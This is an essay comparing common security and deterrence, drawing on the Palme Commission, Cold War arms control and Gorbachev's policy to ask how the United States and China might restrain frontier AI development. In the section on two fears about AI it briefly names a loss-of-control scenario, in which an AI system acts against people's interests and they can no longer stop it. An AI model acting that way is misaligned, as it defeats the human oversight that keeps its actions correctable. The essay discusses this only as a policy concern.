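# Common security as an alternative to deterrence for restraining AI development

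## What is common security, and how does it differ from deterrence?

Common security is the view that a state's lasting safety depends on its rival also feeling safe, so the two must seek security together rather than by making each other less safe. The phrase entered diplomacy in 1982 as the title of a report by an international commission under the Swedish politician Olof Palme. Its usual opposite is deterrence, which prevents an action by threatening a penalty that outweighs the gain. Both ideas developed around nuclear weapons and the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises the same choice for the United States and China. If both would suffer from a catastrophe, is that shared danger enough to restrain them, or does restraint between rivals always require a threat?

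### The security dilemma

Deterrence and common security are two responses to the "security dilemma", which John Herz named in 1950, as Collins (2024) recounts in *Common Security and Arms Control*. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) defines it as a problem in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Private citizens can usually put bars on their windows or move to a quieter street without alarming their neighbors, but a state that builds warships alarms other coastal states.

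Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such navy could also raid Germany's coasts, cut off its trade and isolate its colonies. When Germany began building a powerful fleet, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told King Edward VII that the two cases were not alike. A superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas "no naval victory could bring us any nearer to Berlin". Jervis thinks the British were half right, because the German navy really was a weapon against Britain. But the British tended to forget what Germans knew, that in any quarrel Germany's colonies and trade would be vulnerable to the Royal Navy, whatever Britain intended.

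This is more complicated than the textbook version, in which both sides want only to be left alone, but it is more useful because a government can seldom tell how much of its rival's arming comes from fear and how much from ambition.

Fear can also narrow what officials imagine. Jervis reprints a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. According to the memorandum, Britain would gain a defensive advantage if only it built a line, while Russia would gain an offensive one if only Russia built. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain, but this was still better than letting Russia build alone. On this reasoning, Britain should build. The memorandum never mentions the possibility that neither side builds.

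Those four outcomes are the skeleton of the whole argument. Let C stand for restraint (cooperating) and D for arming (defecting), with a state's own move written first. Jervis compares two games that differ only in how each player ranks the outcomes:

- Stag Hunt: CC > DC > DD > CD
- Prisoner's Dilemma: DC > CC > DD > CD

The Stag Hunt takes its name from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave to chase a rabbit. Everyone likes mutual restraint best, but it collapses if each player suspects that the others will defect, because the worst result is to be the only one who cooperated. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each side would most like to arm while the other holds back, so each is tempted to defect as well as afraid that the other will, and the rational move in a single round is to defect. If the game repeats indefinitely,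 however, each player would give up the power to defect provided that the others gave it up too.

Much of the disagreement over common security is about whether the rivals are in a Stag Hunt or a Prisoner's Dilemma. Reassurance may be enough in a Stag Hunt, where each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to, but it invites exploitation if used alone in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each side does better by defecting whatever the other does.

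### What each policy does about fear

Jervis lists five conditions that make mutual restraint more likely: larger gains from restraint, a smaller loss for the side that gets cheated, a smaller gain from cheating, greater harm from mutual hostility, and a stronger expectation that the other side will cooperate. Deterrence mainly reduces the gain from cheating, by threatening the rival with losses greater than anything an attack could win. It does nothing to calm the rival, and it needs the rival to go on feeling vulnerable. Common security tries to reduce the loss from being cheated and to strengthen the expectation of cooperation. It does this by arranging forces, and information about forces, so that each side has less reason to fear what the other could do.

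In the naval case, a British policy of deterrence would have meant having enough battleships to make any attack ruinous for Germany, and German planners would have seen those battleships as a means of blockade. Under common security, the two countries would have agreed on a ratio of ships, published their building schedules and had some way to count each other's ships. Britain would have had to care whether Germany felt safe, out of self-interest, because a frightened Germany would build more ships.

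The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Policies for Common Security* (1985) bases the idea on the observation that no country can make itself secure in the long run through decisions about its own forces alone, because its security also depends on how potential adversaries act and react. The International Peace Bureau's *Common Security* (2022) summarizes this as "security with" the other side rather than "security against" it.

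When Palme (1982) presented his commission's report to the UN General Assembly, in *Statement by Mr. Olof Palme*, he added an argument specific to nuclear weapons. A nation remains open to nuclear attack however many weapons it acquires, so superiority cannot make it safe. Deterrence might hold for a time, he argued, but nobody could make it foolproof, so peace should rest on "a commitment to joint survival rather than a threat of mutual destruction". He also argued that if superiority is pointless, states should aim for parity. Only the parties themselves can settle what counts as parity, so a state that accepts this aim has already committed itself to negotiating.

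Defenders of deterrence have a better reply to this criticism than critics usually allow, and part of it comes from Jervis. The best situation, he argues, is one in which a state would not suffer greatly if the other cheated but would if cooperation broke down altogether. Mutual deterrence comes close to this when neither side can protect itself, because a little cheating would not be decisive and a war would destroy both. On this view, the threat makes it safer for states to trust each other, since they can wait and see instead of reacting to the first ambiguous sign.

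Collins, a supporter of common security, argues that deterrence preserves the stalemate and offers no way out. In Collins's account, each side replaces its ageing weapons with better ones, the other side responds, and eventually someone reckless comes to power. The point about modernisation seems right. But the claim that deterrence contains no incentive for change goes too far, since the American and Soviet governments negotiated limits on strategic arms in the SALT talks while deterring each other.

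Advocates of common security did not expect simply to swap it for deterrence. Collins quotes the West German politician Egon Bahr, who held that common security could not replace deterrence "in a single sweep". Bahr's sequence began with exchanges of information and ended with numerical limits and cuts. He also described common security as a condition in which neither side could use a military advantage without unacceptable risks, a description that a deterrence theorist could accept. The two policies can coexist on a continent, and even in a treaty, for decades, but their long-term aims differ. Deterrence is meant to keep the stand-off stable, while common security is meant to make both sides less dependent on it. Collins concedes that common security faces an inherent obstacle, because building confidence requires openness and military security requires secrecy.

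### Collective security, collective defence, cooperative security

Several related terms sound almost the same but mean different things. They are easiest to tell apart by who the threat is, who the partners are and what the members promise.

Collective security is an arrangement in which all members promise to act together against any member that commits aggression, without naming an enemy in advance. The encyclopedia article *Collective Security* dates the modern idea to 1914 and says it became famous from about 1931 to 1939, when many people hoped, in vain, that the League of Nations would use it to check Germany, Italy and Japan. Chapter VII of the UN Charter contains a version of it, under which the Security Council can authorise enforcement. Palme kept collective security separate from common security. He offered a UN procedure for border conflicts in the Third World as a "first step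 towards collective security", and said it would need the consent of the Council's permanent members. The United States, Russia and China are permanent members with vetoes, so collective security has little to offer when the danger is a contest between two of them.

Collective defence is an alliance of friendly states against outside threats. NATO is the standard example. Under Article 5 of its 1949 founding treaty, members agree to regard an armed attack on one as an attack on all and to help the member attacked. A stronger alliance can look threatening to a state outside it, as the Royal Navy did to Germany before the First World War.

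Cooperative security is the closest concept to common security, and writers often use the two terms interchangeably. It means preventing threats from forming, through agreed limits, transparency and institutions. John Steinbruner, in his entry *Cooperative Security* in the International Encyclopedia of Political Science, traces it to the United States late in the Cold War. Soviet forces in Europe were arranged to invade if war broke out, but American analysts had come to think that the Soviet Union might want to defend its own territory, given the Second World War. If so, both sides could accept territorial defence as legitimate and agree to restrain offensive operations. They could begin with confidence-building measures, which are agreed steps, such as advance notice or inspection, that let a rival see that no attack is coming.

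After the Soviet collapse, Carter, Perry and Steinbruner (1992), in *A New Concept of Cooperative Security*, expanded this into a design for an inclusive arrangement among the major military establishments. In the version they developed with colleagues, described in Carnegie Quarterly's *Cooperative Engagement* (1994), states would regulate the size, equipment, investment and practices of all their forces. The system would rest on consent rather than coercion, and members would comply because they could see that others were complying and that the limits left them safe. Unlike common security, which Palme had recommended to ideological opponents, the scheme presupposed "fundamentally compatible security objectives". Participants in a working session of the project still included coordinated military action as a last resort in their list of sanctions, according to the Stanford University News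 Service report *Cooperative security is cheaper, more secure, scholars say*.

| Approach | Who is the threat? | Who are the partners? | What do they promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | The rival | None needed | To make an attack cost more than it gains |
| Common security | War itself, and the fear that leads to it | The rival | To show restraint and to give up the search for superiority |
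| Collective security | Any member that turns aggressor | All or most states | To act together against the aggressor |
| Collective defence | A state outside the alliance | Allies | To help any ally under attack |
| Cooperative security | Forces and stockpiles that could make an attack possible | As many states as will join, former enemies included | To limit and disclose their own forces |

Cooperative security has been partly tried. Steinbruner credits the project with helping to start the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States paid to secure and dismantle part of the old Soviet arsenal. In his encyclopedia entry, he estimates that the assistance came to about $1.8 billion between 1991 and 2007 and deactivated some 2,500 weapons delivery systems. He also reports joint work at nearly every permanent site of Russia's nuclear forces. Russia thus gave another nuclear power extensive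 access, but both countries kept their deterrents, and the American force on alert could still devastate Russia and threaten its ability to retaliate. Steinbruner, who had good reason to claim a success, judged that this kept confrontation as the dominant principle and limited how far cooperation could go.

### What China means by the phrase

The Chinese government now also uses the term "common security". In April 2022 Xi Jinping announced a Global Security Initiative to promote "the common security of the world", according to Van Oudenaren's *China's New Global Security Initiative* (2022). *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, explains common security as respecting and safeguarding every country's security, and says that one country's security should not come at the expense of others'. As a general principle, this is hard to distinguish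 from the 1982 report's statement that "States can no longer seek security at each other's expense".

The two versions differ in who would have to change. Palme's commission asked both armed camps to renounce superiority, accept parity and negotiate reductions in their own weapons. The Chinese paper makes sovereignty and non-interference the "basic premise", condemns bloc confrontation and the abuse of unilateral sanctions, and supports arms control in general terms without proposing any new ceiling on China's own forces. Its companion phrase is "indivisible security", which Van Oudenaren traces to the Helsinki Accords of 1975. The Diplomat (2024) treats the two phrases as equivalents in Chinese usage, both meaning that alliances are counterproductive when they build up their own security while reducing another country's. It also notes that Russia used indivisible security to justify its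 full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Kallio's paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, *China's Global Initiatives* (2024), is subtitled "Common security in the service of national interest".

Hostility to alliances also exists outside Beijing. *Common Security 2022* (2022), a restatement of the 1982 principles by the Olof Palme International Center, International Peace Bureau and International Trade Union Confederation, proposes discouraging new military alliances and reassessing existing ones. Palme's own proposals for Europe, by contrast, took NATO and the Warsaw Pact as given and asked them to reach agreements with each other. An American official who hears "common security" from a Chinese counterpart today could reasonably take it as a complaint about US alliances in Asia, and Chinese support for the phrase does not imply support for the 1982 programme.

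### Two fears about AI

Governments have two reasons to fear frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. One is that a rival will gain an advantage from it. The same fear arose in the argument over the hydrogen bomb, when advocates of a crash programme warned, in a line that Jervis quotes, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." Opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive coming second. The other reason is that an accident could harm everyone, almost regardless of whose laboratory built the system. The main concern is a loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests.

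The two fears push governments toward conflicting policies. A government that fears its rival's advantage has reason to move fast and keep secrets, and perhaps to make threats, as in the proposed deterrence regime called MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction), under which states would disable a rival's bid for AI dominance. If it also fears an accident, it has reason to slow down, tell the rival about failures, and want the rival's laboratories to be well run. When one government finds a better way to control a powerful system, sharing the method may prevent a disaster abroad, but it may also remove the obstacle that was slowing its rival down.

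Palme's commission feared war, and a state's own arsenal would not destroy it while peace held. With AI, a state might win the race and still fall victim to its own system. Applying common security to AI is therefore an inference from the Cold War argument. The claim that neither rival can be safe alone is easy to believe about accidents, but much harder to believe about one rival gaining an advantage over the other.

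## What did the Palme Commission propose in 1982?

Willy Brandt, the former West German chancellor, first suggested the commission to Palme, who had served on the independent commission on international development that Brandt chaired. When that work ended, Brandt proposed that Palme continue with a group on disarmament. Palme was available because he had missed returning to office by 4,202 votes in Sweden's 1979 election, as his former aide Hans Dahlgren recalls in *Egon Bahr und die Idee der Gemeinsamen Sicherheit*. The UN General Assembly became involved only at the end, although the International Peace Bureau attributes the commission to an Assembly decision. In December 1982 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to send the finished report to the UN's own Disarmament Commission, according to his covering note in the Palme Commission's *Sécurité collective* (1983), the UN's French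 edition of the report.

The commission first met in Vienna in September 1980. Soviet troops were fighting in Afghanistan, Iran was holding American embassy staff hostage, and the US Senate was refusing to ratify SALT II, the latest treaty limiting strategic nuclear arms. In Europe, the Soviet Union was replacing older missiles with the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads, and NATO had decided to deploy Pershing II ballistic missiles and cruise missiles. Palme remembered someone saying at the first meeting that the most urgent task was to help save SALT II. Large peace movements were also growing in Western Europe and North America, and Palme later gave them much of the credit for reviving stalled talks.

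### Who signed

The report lists 17 members, one of whom left before the commission finished its work. Cyrus Vance had been US secretary of state, and David Owen had been British foreign secretary. Georgi Arbatov sat on the Soviet Central Committee and was an expert on American affairs, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Finally, a little optimism on nuclear arms reductions* noted. Józef Cyrankiewicz was a former prime minister of Poland, and Egon Bahr had been Brandt's closest adviser. Others, including Olusegun Obasanjo of Nigeria and Alfonso García Robles of Mexico, came from neutral and developing countries.

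They all served in a personal capacity, so their signatures committed no government. This independence was probably more real for some than for others. Vance and Owen were out of office and could sign what they liked, whereas Arbatov is unlikely to have put his name to anything that Moscow strongly opposed. (Arbatov's memoirs, according to the International Peace Bureau, describe the discussions as having transformed his view of the world.)

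The Palme Commission's members, who included a former American secretary of state and a member of the Soviet Central Committee, agreed that American and Soviet nuclear forces were roughly equal overall. The Soviet Union led in land-based missiles and the United States led in bombers. The two countries also introduced new weapons at different times, so either could appear to be pulling ahead, depending on the year chosen. Each used such comparisons to justify new programmes.

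They managed this partly by not assigning blame. "We did not try to find out who was guilty of what," Palme told the UN. The drawback of that approach is clear in the report's discussion of UN peacekeeping, which lists Afghanistan among current conflicts without mentioning who had invaded it. The same discussion accuses South Africa, which had no member on the commission, of aggression.

### Bahr's idea

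Bahr supplied the central idea. Dahlgren considers his paper the most important of the 42 background papers that the commission received, and its title, "Gemeinsame Sicherheit" (common security), became the title of the report. Bahr described how he arrived at the idea in an interview with the peace researcher Metta Spencer, *Egon Bahr, (common security idea) 1994*. Late in 1980, Palme asked him to think about the rules of security in the nuclear age. Bahr started from mutual assured destruction, the condition in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. Because neither side could then win a major nuclear war, he concluded, to his own astonishment, that the potential enemy becomes a partner in one's security.

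Common security began with a premise it shares with deterrence. Bahr accepted the strategists' picture of what a nuclear war would be like but drew a different political conclusion from it.

He had dealt with opponents this way before. In the 1960s and 1970s he and Brandt had designed *Ostpolitik*, West Germany's policy of negotiating with the communist governments to its east, and in 1970 Brandt had travelled to Erfurt to meet the East German premier, Willi Stoph. By the 1980s that policy was in trouble. Rittberger and Werbik (1986), in *Polyzentrisches Sicherheitssystem und friedliche Ko-Evolution in Europa*, asked whether "gemeinsame Sicherheit" (common security) could be the key concept of European security policy, now that détente was crumbling and governments were again looking to armaments for safety. Germans had a particular reason to care, because both alliances kept nuclear weapons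 close to the border between the two German states, in one of the most densely populated parts of Europe, and in a war those weapons might have gone off there within days.

### From an unwinnable war to common security

The Palme Commission started from the premise that no arsenal can remove a country's vulnerability to nuclear attack. It saw no effective defence against missiles, then or in the foreseeable future, so it concluded that nobody could win a nuclear war. It also rejected the idea of a limited nuclear war lasting days or months. In a passage that Palme read to the UN, the Commission said that anyone planning for such a war had to make "incredible assumptions" about the rationality of leaders under intense pressure, and about whether command systems and military discipline would survive.

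The commission went beyond the view that each side needs only enough weapons to retaliate, because it thought that competition for superiority was itself a cause of war. In the extreme case of the security dilemma, a government decides that war is coming anyway and that the balance will only get worse, so it attacks first. The competition harms both sides even without a war. The commission estimated world military spending at about $650 billion a year, more than 5% of all national income, and warned that states arming against foreign threats risked economic stagnation and social breakdown at home.

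If a state can neither defend itself nor become safe by getting ahead, its survival depends on what its adversary decides. The commissioners wrote, in a line Collins quotes, that even the most powerful states are "dependent in the end upon the good sense and restraint of other nations". This gives each side a selfish reason to calm the other, as it did in the naval race before 1914. The commissioners asked only that governments put peace ahead of ideology and keep their disputes from turning into wars or preparations for war. They did not expect East and West to grow more alike or stop quarrelling.

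A supporter of deterrence could accept most of this and reply that fear of retaliation produces the restraint. The commission differs from that position by also claiming that stability based on arms cannot last indefinitely. The commissioners had reasons for believing this but did not estimate how long such stability might last. More than forty years without a nuclear war suggests that it can last a long time, but does not refute their claim, because a small yearly risk could easily have produced the same record.

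### The six principles

The commission turned this argument into six principles for national policy.

| Principle | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Every nation has a right to security | Treating a rival's ideology as a reason to keep it insecure |
| Force is not a legitimate way to settle disputes between nations | Wars of national ambition and loose claims of self-defence, though states may still defend themselves and help a victim of attack under the UN Charter |
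| National policy must show restraint | Seeking advantage by piling up arms, by negotiating without giving anything, or by using force |
| Military superiority cannot provide security | Trying to get or stay ahead instead of accepting parity |
| Common security requires arms cuts and limits on the quality of weapons | Settling for parity at existing levels, or cutting numbers while building deadlier weapons |
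| Governments should not link arms talks to political events | Breaking off talks to punish a rival, or offering them as a reward |

The fourth principle is harder to apply than it looks. The commissioners wanted parity to allow for differences in geography, history and military tradition rather than require identical forces, and they conceded that it was partly subjective. Their survey of the nuclear balance shows that each side was alert to the other's advantages and tended to overlook its own, so two governments could accept parity in good faith and still disagree about which of them had to reduce its forces.

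The principle against linkage is also in tension with another of the commission's claims. The commissioners reasoned that an arms agreement is worth having only if it makes both sides safer, so a government that suspends talks to punish its rival also punishes itself. But they wrote that arms talks and wider political accommodation cannot get far without each other. Even if a government does not deliberately link arms talks to other disputes, an invasion elsewhere can still turn its own legislators against a treaty.

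### The proposals and what became of them

Palme divided the programme into measures that governments could carry out within two years and others that would take up to five. He said that none required a government to abandon its basic convictions. In his introduction to the report, he stressed that the commission was not asking any country to act alone, because it wanted negotiated and balanced limits.

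The commission put troop cuts in Europe first because other proposals depended on them. NATO had brought nuclear weapons into Europe to make up for what it saw as its weakness in conventional forces, so the commission made rough conventional parity a precondition for removing those weapons. NATO and the Warsaw Pact were already negotiating over troops in Vienna, and the commission urged their foreign ministers to meet, resolve the remaining problems and conclude an agreement before the end of 1982. The two sides missed that deadline. UNIDIR's *Conventional forces and arms limitation in Europe*, written while governments were preparing a new conference to take over the task, finds them still divided over how to make reductions. A treaty limiting the major armaments of both alliances came only in 1990, as Collins recounts.

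The most controversial proposal was a zone in Central Europe free of battlefield nuclear weapons, the short-range arms meant for use against troops near the front. It would initially have extended 150 kilometres on either side of the line between the blocs, with a limited number of on-site inspections when one side challenged the other. The commissioners feared that commanders would feel pressure to use these weapons early in a war, and thought moving them back would gain time. Barry Blechman, an expert who worked for the commission, remembered tensions among its members over the zone.

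Critics objected that the zone would have little military value and that either side could quickly bring the weapons back. Palme answered that if the zone mattered so little, agreeing to it carried equally little risk. On the second objection, he said that one does not move nuclear weapons around like sacks of potatoes, but admitted that they could probably be brought back. The British government was not persuaded. When a peer suggested in November 1982 that the zone was one of the report's most interesting proposals, the minister replied, "No, my Lords" (Hansard, 1982). Another British minister gave fuller reasons in a written answer in June 1989 (Hansard, *Nuclear Weapons Germany*), arguing that weapons outside the zone could still hit targets within it, that inspectors would struggle to verify it, and that in a crisis each side might rush its weapons back in, making war more likely.

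The commission feared that commanders would fire forward weapons too soon in the first days of a crisis, while the British government feared a race to bring them forward again at that time. The British objection was serious because the proposed inspections could have exposed such a race but could not have stopped it.

Palme tried to rescue the idea after he became prime minister again in October 1982. His government sent out a diplomatic note proposing the zone, and leaked documents showed that Bahr had drafted much of it, according to a hostile article in The Spectator (1983). Swedish conservatives accused Palme of letting a foreigner influence the country's foreign policy. By March 1983 the same writer described the plan as "killed stone dead". But in 1985 Brandt and the East German leader Erich Honecker agreed that their parties would work on it together. The resulting text by the SPD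 and SED (1986), the West German Social Democrats and the East German ruling party, endorsed a nuclear-free corridor along the commission's lines. An agreement between two parties could not bind either alliance, and the corridor was never created.

Chemical weapons were an easier case. The commission wanted a chemical-weapon-free zone in Europe and a worldwide ban. Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the weapons worldwide, in 1993, leaving little purpose for a separate European zone. Collins plausibly suggests that many countries gave these weapons up fairly quickly because they were of limited use for strategic deterrence or fighting. If so, this success is weak evidence that common security can restrain weapons that governments consider decisive.

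The proposed ban on all nuclear tests is still incomplete. In 1982 the British government said it wanted to work for one and identified verification as the hard part. Forty years later, the Olof Palme International Center, the International Peace Bureau and the International Trade Union Confederation were still calling for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty to enter into force.

The Palme Commission proposed that the permanent members of the Security Council agree a "political concordat" to make the UN procedure for Third World border conflicts work. They would promise in advance to support UN forces sent to prevent a war, or at least not to vote against them. The commission explained that it did not extend the scheme to the whole world because disputes elsewhere would involve NATO or the Warsaw Pact, and insisting on including them would probably delay any agreement. It therefore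 relied on common security for the rivalry between the two alliances, because it did not expect collective security to work there. The French edition obscures this distinction because its translators used "sécurité collective" for both ideas.

Blechman recalled that arms control organisations in the United States liked the report, but the press and the political establishment were much less enthusiastic. He described the political atmosphere at the time as "the opposite of the Palme Commission".

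### Deterrence in the meantime

Palme wanted common security to replace what he called "the present expedient of deterrence through armaments". Yet the programme would have left smaller, more evenly matched American and Soviet arsenals in place for years, and the commission did not settle what purpose they would serve during that time. Two nuclear powers with equal forces and no defences still deter each other, whatever their official doctrine. In his UN speech, Palme mentioned the disagreements over military doctrine and the credibility of deterrence but said "I will not go into that."

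The omission may have helped people as far apart as Vance and Arbatov to sign. But a government that accepted the whole report would still not have known how few weapons were enough, or how to respond if its rival cheated halfway through the reductions. Because the commission had made nuclear withdrawals in Europe wait for conventional parity, the stalemate in Vienna held up the nuclear withdrawals too.

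### The 2022 successor

The commission issued another report, *A world at peace*, in 1989, three years after Palme's assassination. *Common Security 2022* restated the commission's ideas more fully. It grew out of a 2020 conversation between the heads of the Olof Palme International Center and the International Peace Bureau. Its advisory commission included Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, the Russian scholar Alexey Gromyko and the Chinese scholar Tong Zhao. But according to a note in the report, its views are not necessarily those of every adviser. This gives it less authority than the 1982 report, which drew much of its authority from the signatures of people on opposite sides.

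*Common Security 2022* kept the Palme Commission's core idea and its rejection of nuclear deterrence. It widened the subject from states to people, and added climate change, pandemics, inequality and the role of women in peace negotiations. Its six principles begin with a right to "human security" and end with a call to extend regulation and international law to new military technologies, including artificial intelligence. Its concern about AI is with weapons, and it proposes banning autonomous weapons and automated command of nuclear forces.

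The new list has no counterpart to two of the original principles, the one against seeking superiority and the one against linkage. These were the rules for how two hostile governments should bargain with each other, so the new list is less useful to anyone interested in the United States and China.

Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine while the 2022 report was being finished. The report called the invasion "a catastrophic breakdown in common security" and a flagrant violation of the UN Charter, and urged a ceasefire and a peace settlement without delay. It was launched on 21 April 2022 (Sundström, 2022), eight weeks into the war. In her foreword, Anna Sundström, who headed the Palme Center, expected some readers to find it naïve to talk about common security at such a moment, and argued that the war made it more necessary. The timing was especially bad for the report's recommendation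 against new military alliances. Less than a month after the launch, Sweden applied to join NATO under a government led by Palme's party, with Dahlgren as one of its ministers.

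## Did common security change Soviet arms policy?

The Palme Commission's report bound no government, but one of its signatories, Georgi Arbatov, was well placed to influence Soviet policy. He had founded Moscow's institute for the study of the United States and Canada, and he advised Soviet leaders from Leonid Brezhnev to Mikhail Gorbachev, according to The Moscow Times' *A True Perestroika Scholar* (2010). Less than four years after the report appeared, Gorbachev repeated its central argument to a Communist Party congress. By the end of 1988 he had agreed to eliminate a whole class of nuclear missiles and promised to withdraw tank divisions from Eastern Europe. Scholars still disagree about how much common security influenced these decisions. The answer matters a good deal to the case for common security, because it is hard to think of another great power that has come so close to adopting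 it.

### Arbatov's briefings

In a 1994 interview with Metta Spencer, Egon Bahr described how the idea of common security reached Gorbachev. At a commission meeting, Arbatov privately advised Bahr to keep an eye on Gorbachev, a promising young man. Bahr learned that Gorbachev was responsible for agriculture and decided to forget the name. When they met in about April 1985, a few weeks after Gorbachev took power, Gorbachev explained common security to Bahr as if he had thought of it himself. Bahr later asked Arbatov how this had happened. Arbatov replied that he had briefed Gorbachev whenever he came home from the commission, and that Gorbachev had absorbed the ideas so thoroughly that he took them for his own.

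The story may not be reliable. Bahr recalled the conversation by telephone nine years later and was unsure of the month. He knew of the briefings only from Arbatov. The story also makes both men look good, Bahr for coming up with the idea and Arbatov for delivering it.

In Bahr and Spencer, Arbatov is reported to have said that Gorbachev came to power with a clear foreign policy but only vague plans at home. But Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser, Anatoli Cherniaev, writes in *Gorbachev's Foreign Policy* that Gorbachev took several years to work out the "new thinking", the doctrine that security in the nuclear age must be mutual. After his first summit with Ronald Reagan, in November 1985, Gorbachev still saw the president as the leader of a hostile imperialist world. Cherniaev also rejects the view that academic institutes such as Arbatov's originated the policy. In his account, the academics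 supplied some elements, including the indivisibility of security, only after Gorbachev had chosen his course.

Cherniaev has loyalties of his own, and he gives much of the credit to Gorbachev's conscience and peasant upbringing. In *Moving to Globalization*, a commentary on Cherniaev's essay, David Holloway, a historian of Soviet nuclear policy, agrees that the institutes did not give Gorbachev a finished set of ideas in 1985. But he adds that they employed specialists who had been developing unorthodox views for years, and that Gorbachev could draw on these specialists once he allowed them to speak.

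The two versions may conflict less than they seem. Gorbachev could have adopted the idea that neither side can be safe alone, and enjoyed explaining it to visitors, long before he knew how to act on it. In December 1984, before he took power, he told Margaret Thatcher that the nuclear age required new political thinking, though Cherniaev concedes that this was hardly an elaborate concept.

Gorbachev's public statements are better evidence than anyone's memory. At the party congress in February 1986, he declared that security between the Soviet Union and the United States "can only be mutual". He also promised to give nobody grounds for fear, "even imagined ones". The second remark addresses the security dilemma directly, because it accepts that a rival's fear matters even when it is mistaken. *Ideas do not float freely* (Risse-Kappen, 1994) uses the speech as central evidence that the Palme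 Commission influenced Soviet policy. The speech also contains long passages of the old doctrine of worldwide class struggle.

Gorbachev said more than once that the Palme Commission had influenced his new thinking. In 1988 he told Willy Brandt that it drew on the reports of several international commissions, including Palme's. In his retrospective essay *Perestroika and New Thinking* (2021), he again listed the commission among the doctrine's origins, alongside Albert Einstein, Bertrand Russell, the peace movements of the 1950s and 1960s, and Kennedy and Khrushchev's retreat from the brink in the Cuban missile crisis. In 1988 he had an obvious reason to flatter West European Social Democrats, whose support he was seeking, but he still named the commission as one source among several in 2021, when he no longer had that reason.

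*Domestic Politics and Norm Diffusion in International Relations*, the collection in which Risse-Kappen (later Risse) reprinted his 1994 article, describes several routes besides Arbatov by which common security ideas reached the Soviet Union. The West German Social Democrats met regularly with the ruling parties of Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union to discuss security. The Palme report, published in Moscow, gave Soviet readers Western estimates of the conventional military balance. Western specialists on military reform had their own contacts, although Knight (2026), in a participant's account for the Project on Defense Alternatives, describes ideas that reached Gorbachev only after intermediaries had selected and digested them.

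Gorbachev very probably got some of his language about security from the commission, directly or through others. It is much harder to show that the language changed what he did. Risse-Kappen admits in a footnote that tracing this influence requires detailed records of how leaders made their decisions, and that by this standard his evidence "still is not satisfactory".

### What the Soviet Union gave up

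On 15 January 1986 Gorbachev proposed eliminating all nuclear weapons by the year 2000. Western governments took it for propaganda, and several of his own colleagues thought he was showing off. Arbatov presented the plan that month in Delhi, at the last meeting of the Palme Commission that Palme attended. Bahr told him it lacked a proposal on conventional forces in Europe, where the Soviet Union was superior. Arbatov admitted this and said one would follow.

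Soviet arms policy changed first on missiles. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev offered to halve all types of strategic weapons and to remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe, but the summit ended without an agreement. In February 1987 the Politburo agreed to negotiate over its intermediate-range SS-20 missiles separately from the rest of the package. Gorbachev and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington that December.

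Under the treaty both countries gave up the same class of missiles, but the Soviet Union had to destroy far more of them because it had built far more. Each country also admitted the other's inspectors to its missile sites. These terms roughly match the fourth Palme principle. A government seeking advantage would compare how much each side surrendered, and by that measure Moscow lost. One that accepted parity would compare what each side had left, and neither had any missiles of that class.

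Gorbachev fulfilled Arbatov's promise about conventional forces on 7 December 1988, when he announced at the United Nations that the Soviet Union would unilaterally cut its armed forces by 500,000 men. It would also withdraw armoured divisions and airborne assault units from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary by 1991. According to Cherniaev, Gorbachev told the aides drafting the speech to admit that the Soviet Union had more troops in central Europe than NATO did. He said Western public opinion would hardly support Soviet policy as long as that remained true.

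Bahr had given Gorbachev the same advice. He recalls telling him that mutual assured destruction made nuclear superiority unnecessary, and that it was Soviet conventional superiority that Western Europeans feared. At a conference around that time, Bahr asked Henry Kissinger what he would make of a Soviet offer to accept a real balance in conventional forces. Kissinger called it unthinkable. When Bahr pressed him, he said such an offer would mark the eve of a new era.

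The cuts Gorbachev announced in his 1988 speech served the Palme Commission's first priority, conventional parity in Europe, but the commission had wanted negotiated cuts and the Soviet Union made these unilaterally. The commission's ideas can better explain why Gorbachev cut those particular forces than why he did not insist on something in exchange.

### What was new

Earlier Soviet leaders had understood that a nuclear war would be a disaster. Khrushchev declared in 1956 that world war was avoidable, and Brezhnev signed a treaty limiting strategic arms. Yet the party programme of 1961 still defined peaceful coexistence as a form of the class struggle. On that view, the Soviet Union could avoid war and still expect to win in the end, with military power as one of the means. Cherniaev's summary of the new thinking drops this expectation. He writes that any approach to security that presumes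 victory for one side creates permanent tension and could end in war.

Holloway points out that few of the individual precepts were original, since many people outside the Soviet Union already believed that security in the nuclear age had to be mutual. In his view, the important innovation was that Gorbachev abandoned the Leninist analysis of imperialism, which placed the struggle between capital and labour at the centre of world politics. The Soviet Union ultimately stopped trying to maintain an alternative international system and asked to join the existing one.

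Gorbachev went well beyond the 1982 report, which had assumed that the two systems would remain rivals. Cherniaev writes that Gorbachev's UN speech in December 1988 contained not a trace of Marxism-Leninism. The Cold War's end is therefore an imperfect test of common security, because the most dramatic Soviet concessions came from a government that was giving up the rivalry itself. Nobody can tell from this case how far it would have gone if it had meant to go on competing. Supporters of common security who cite Gorbachev as a precedent for the United States and China should admit this difference, since neither country shows any sign of abandoning its political system.

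### Was it the economy?

The best-documented alternative explanation is that the Soviet Union could no longer afford the contest. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, complain that their colleagues had produced dozens of elaborate models of how ideas changed Soviet policy but had made little effort to measure the economic pressure. They supply the measurements, which are grim:

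- Soviet growth had been slowing since 1960, and the rate halved between 1975 and 1980.
- In the decade before 1985 the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster, on CIA estimates that probably flattered the Soviet side.
- Soviet output peaked in 1970 at 57% of the American level, and many economists consider even that figure much too high.
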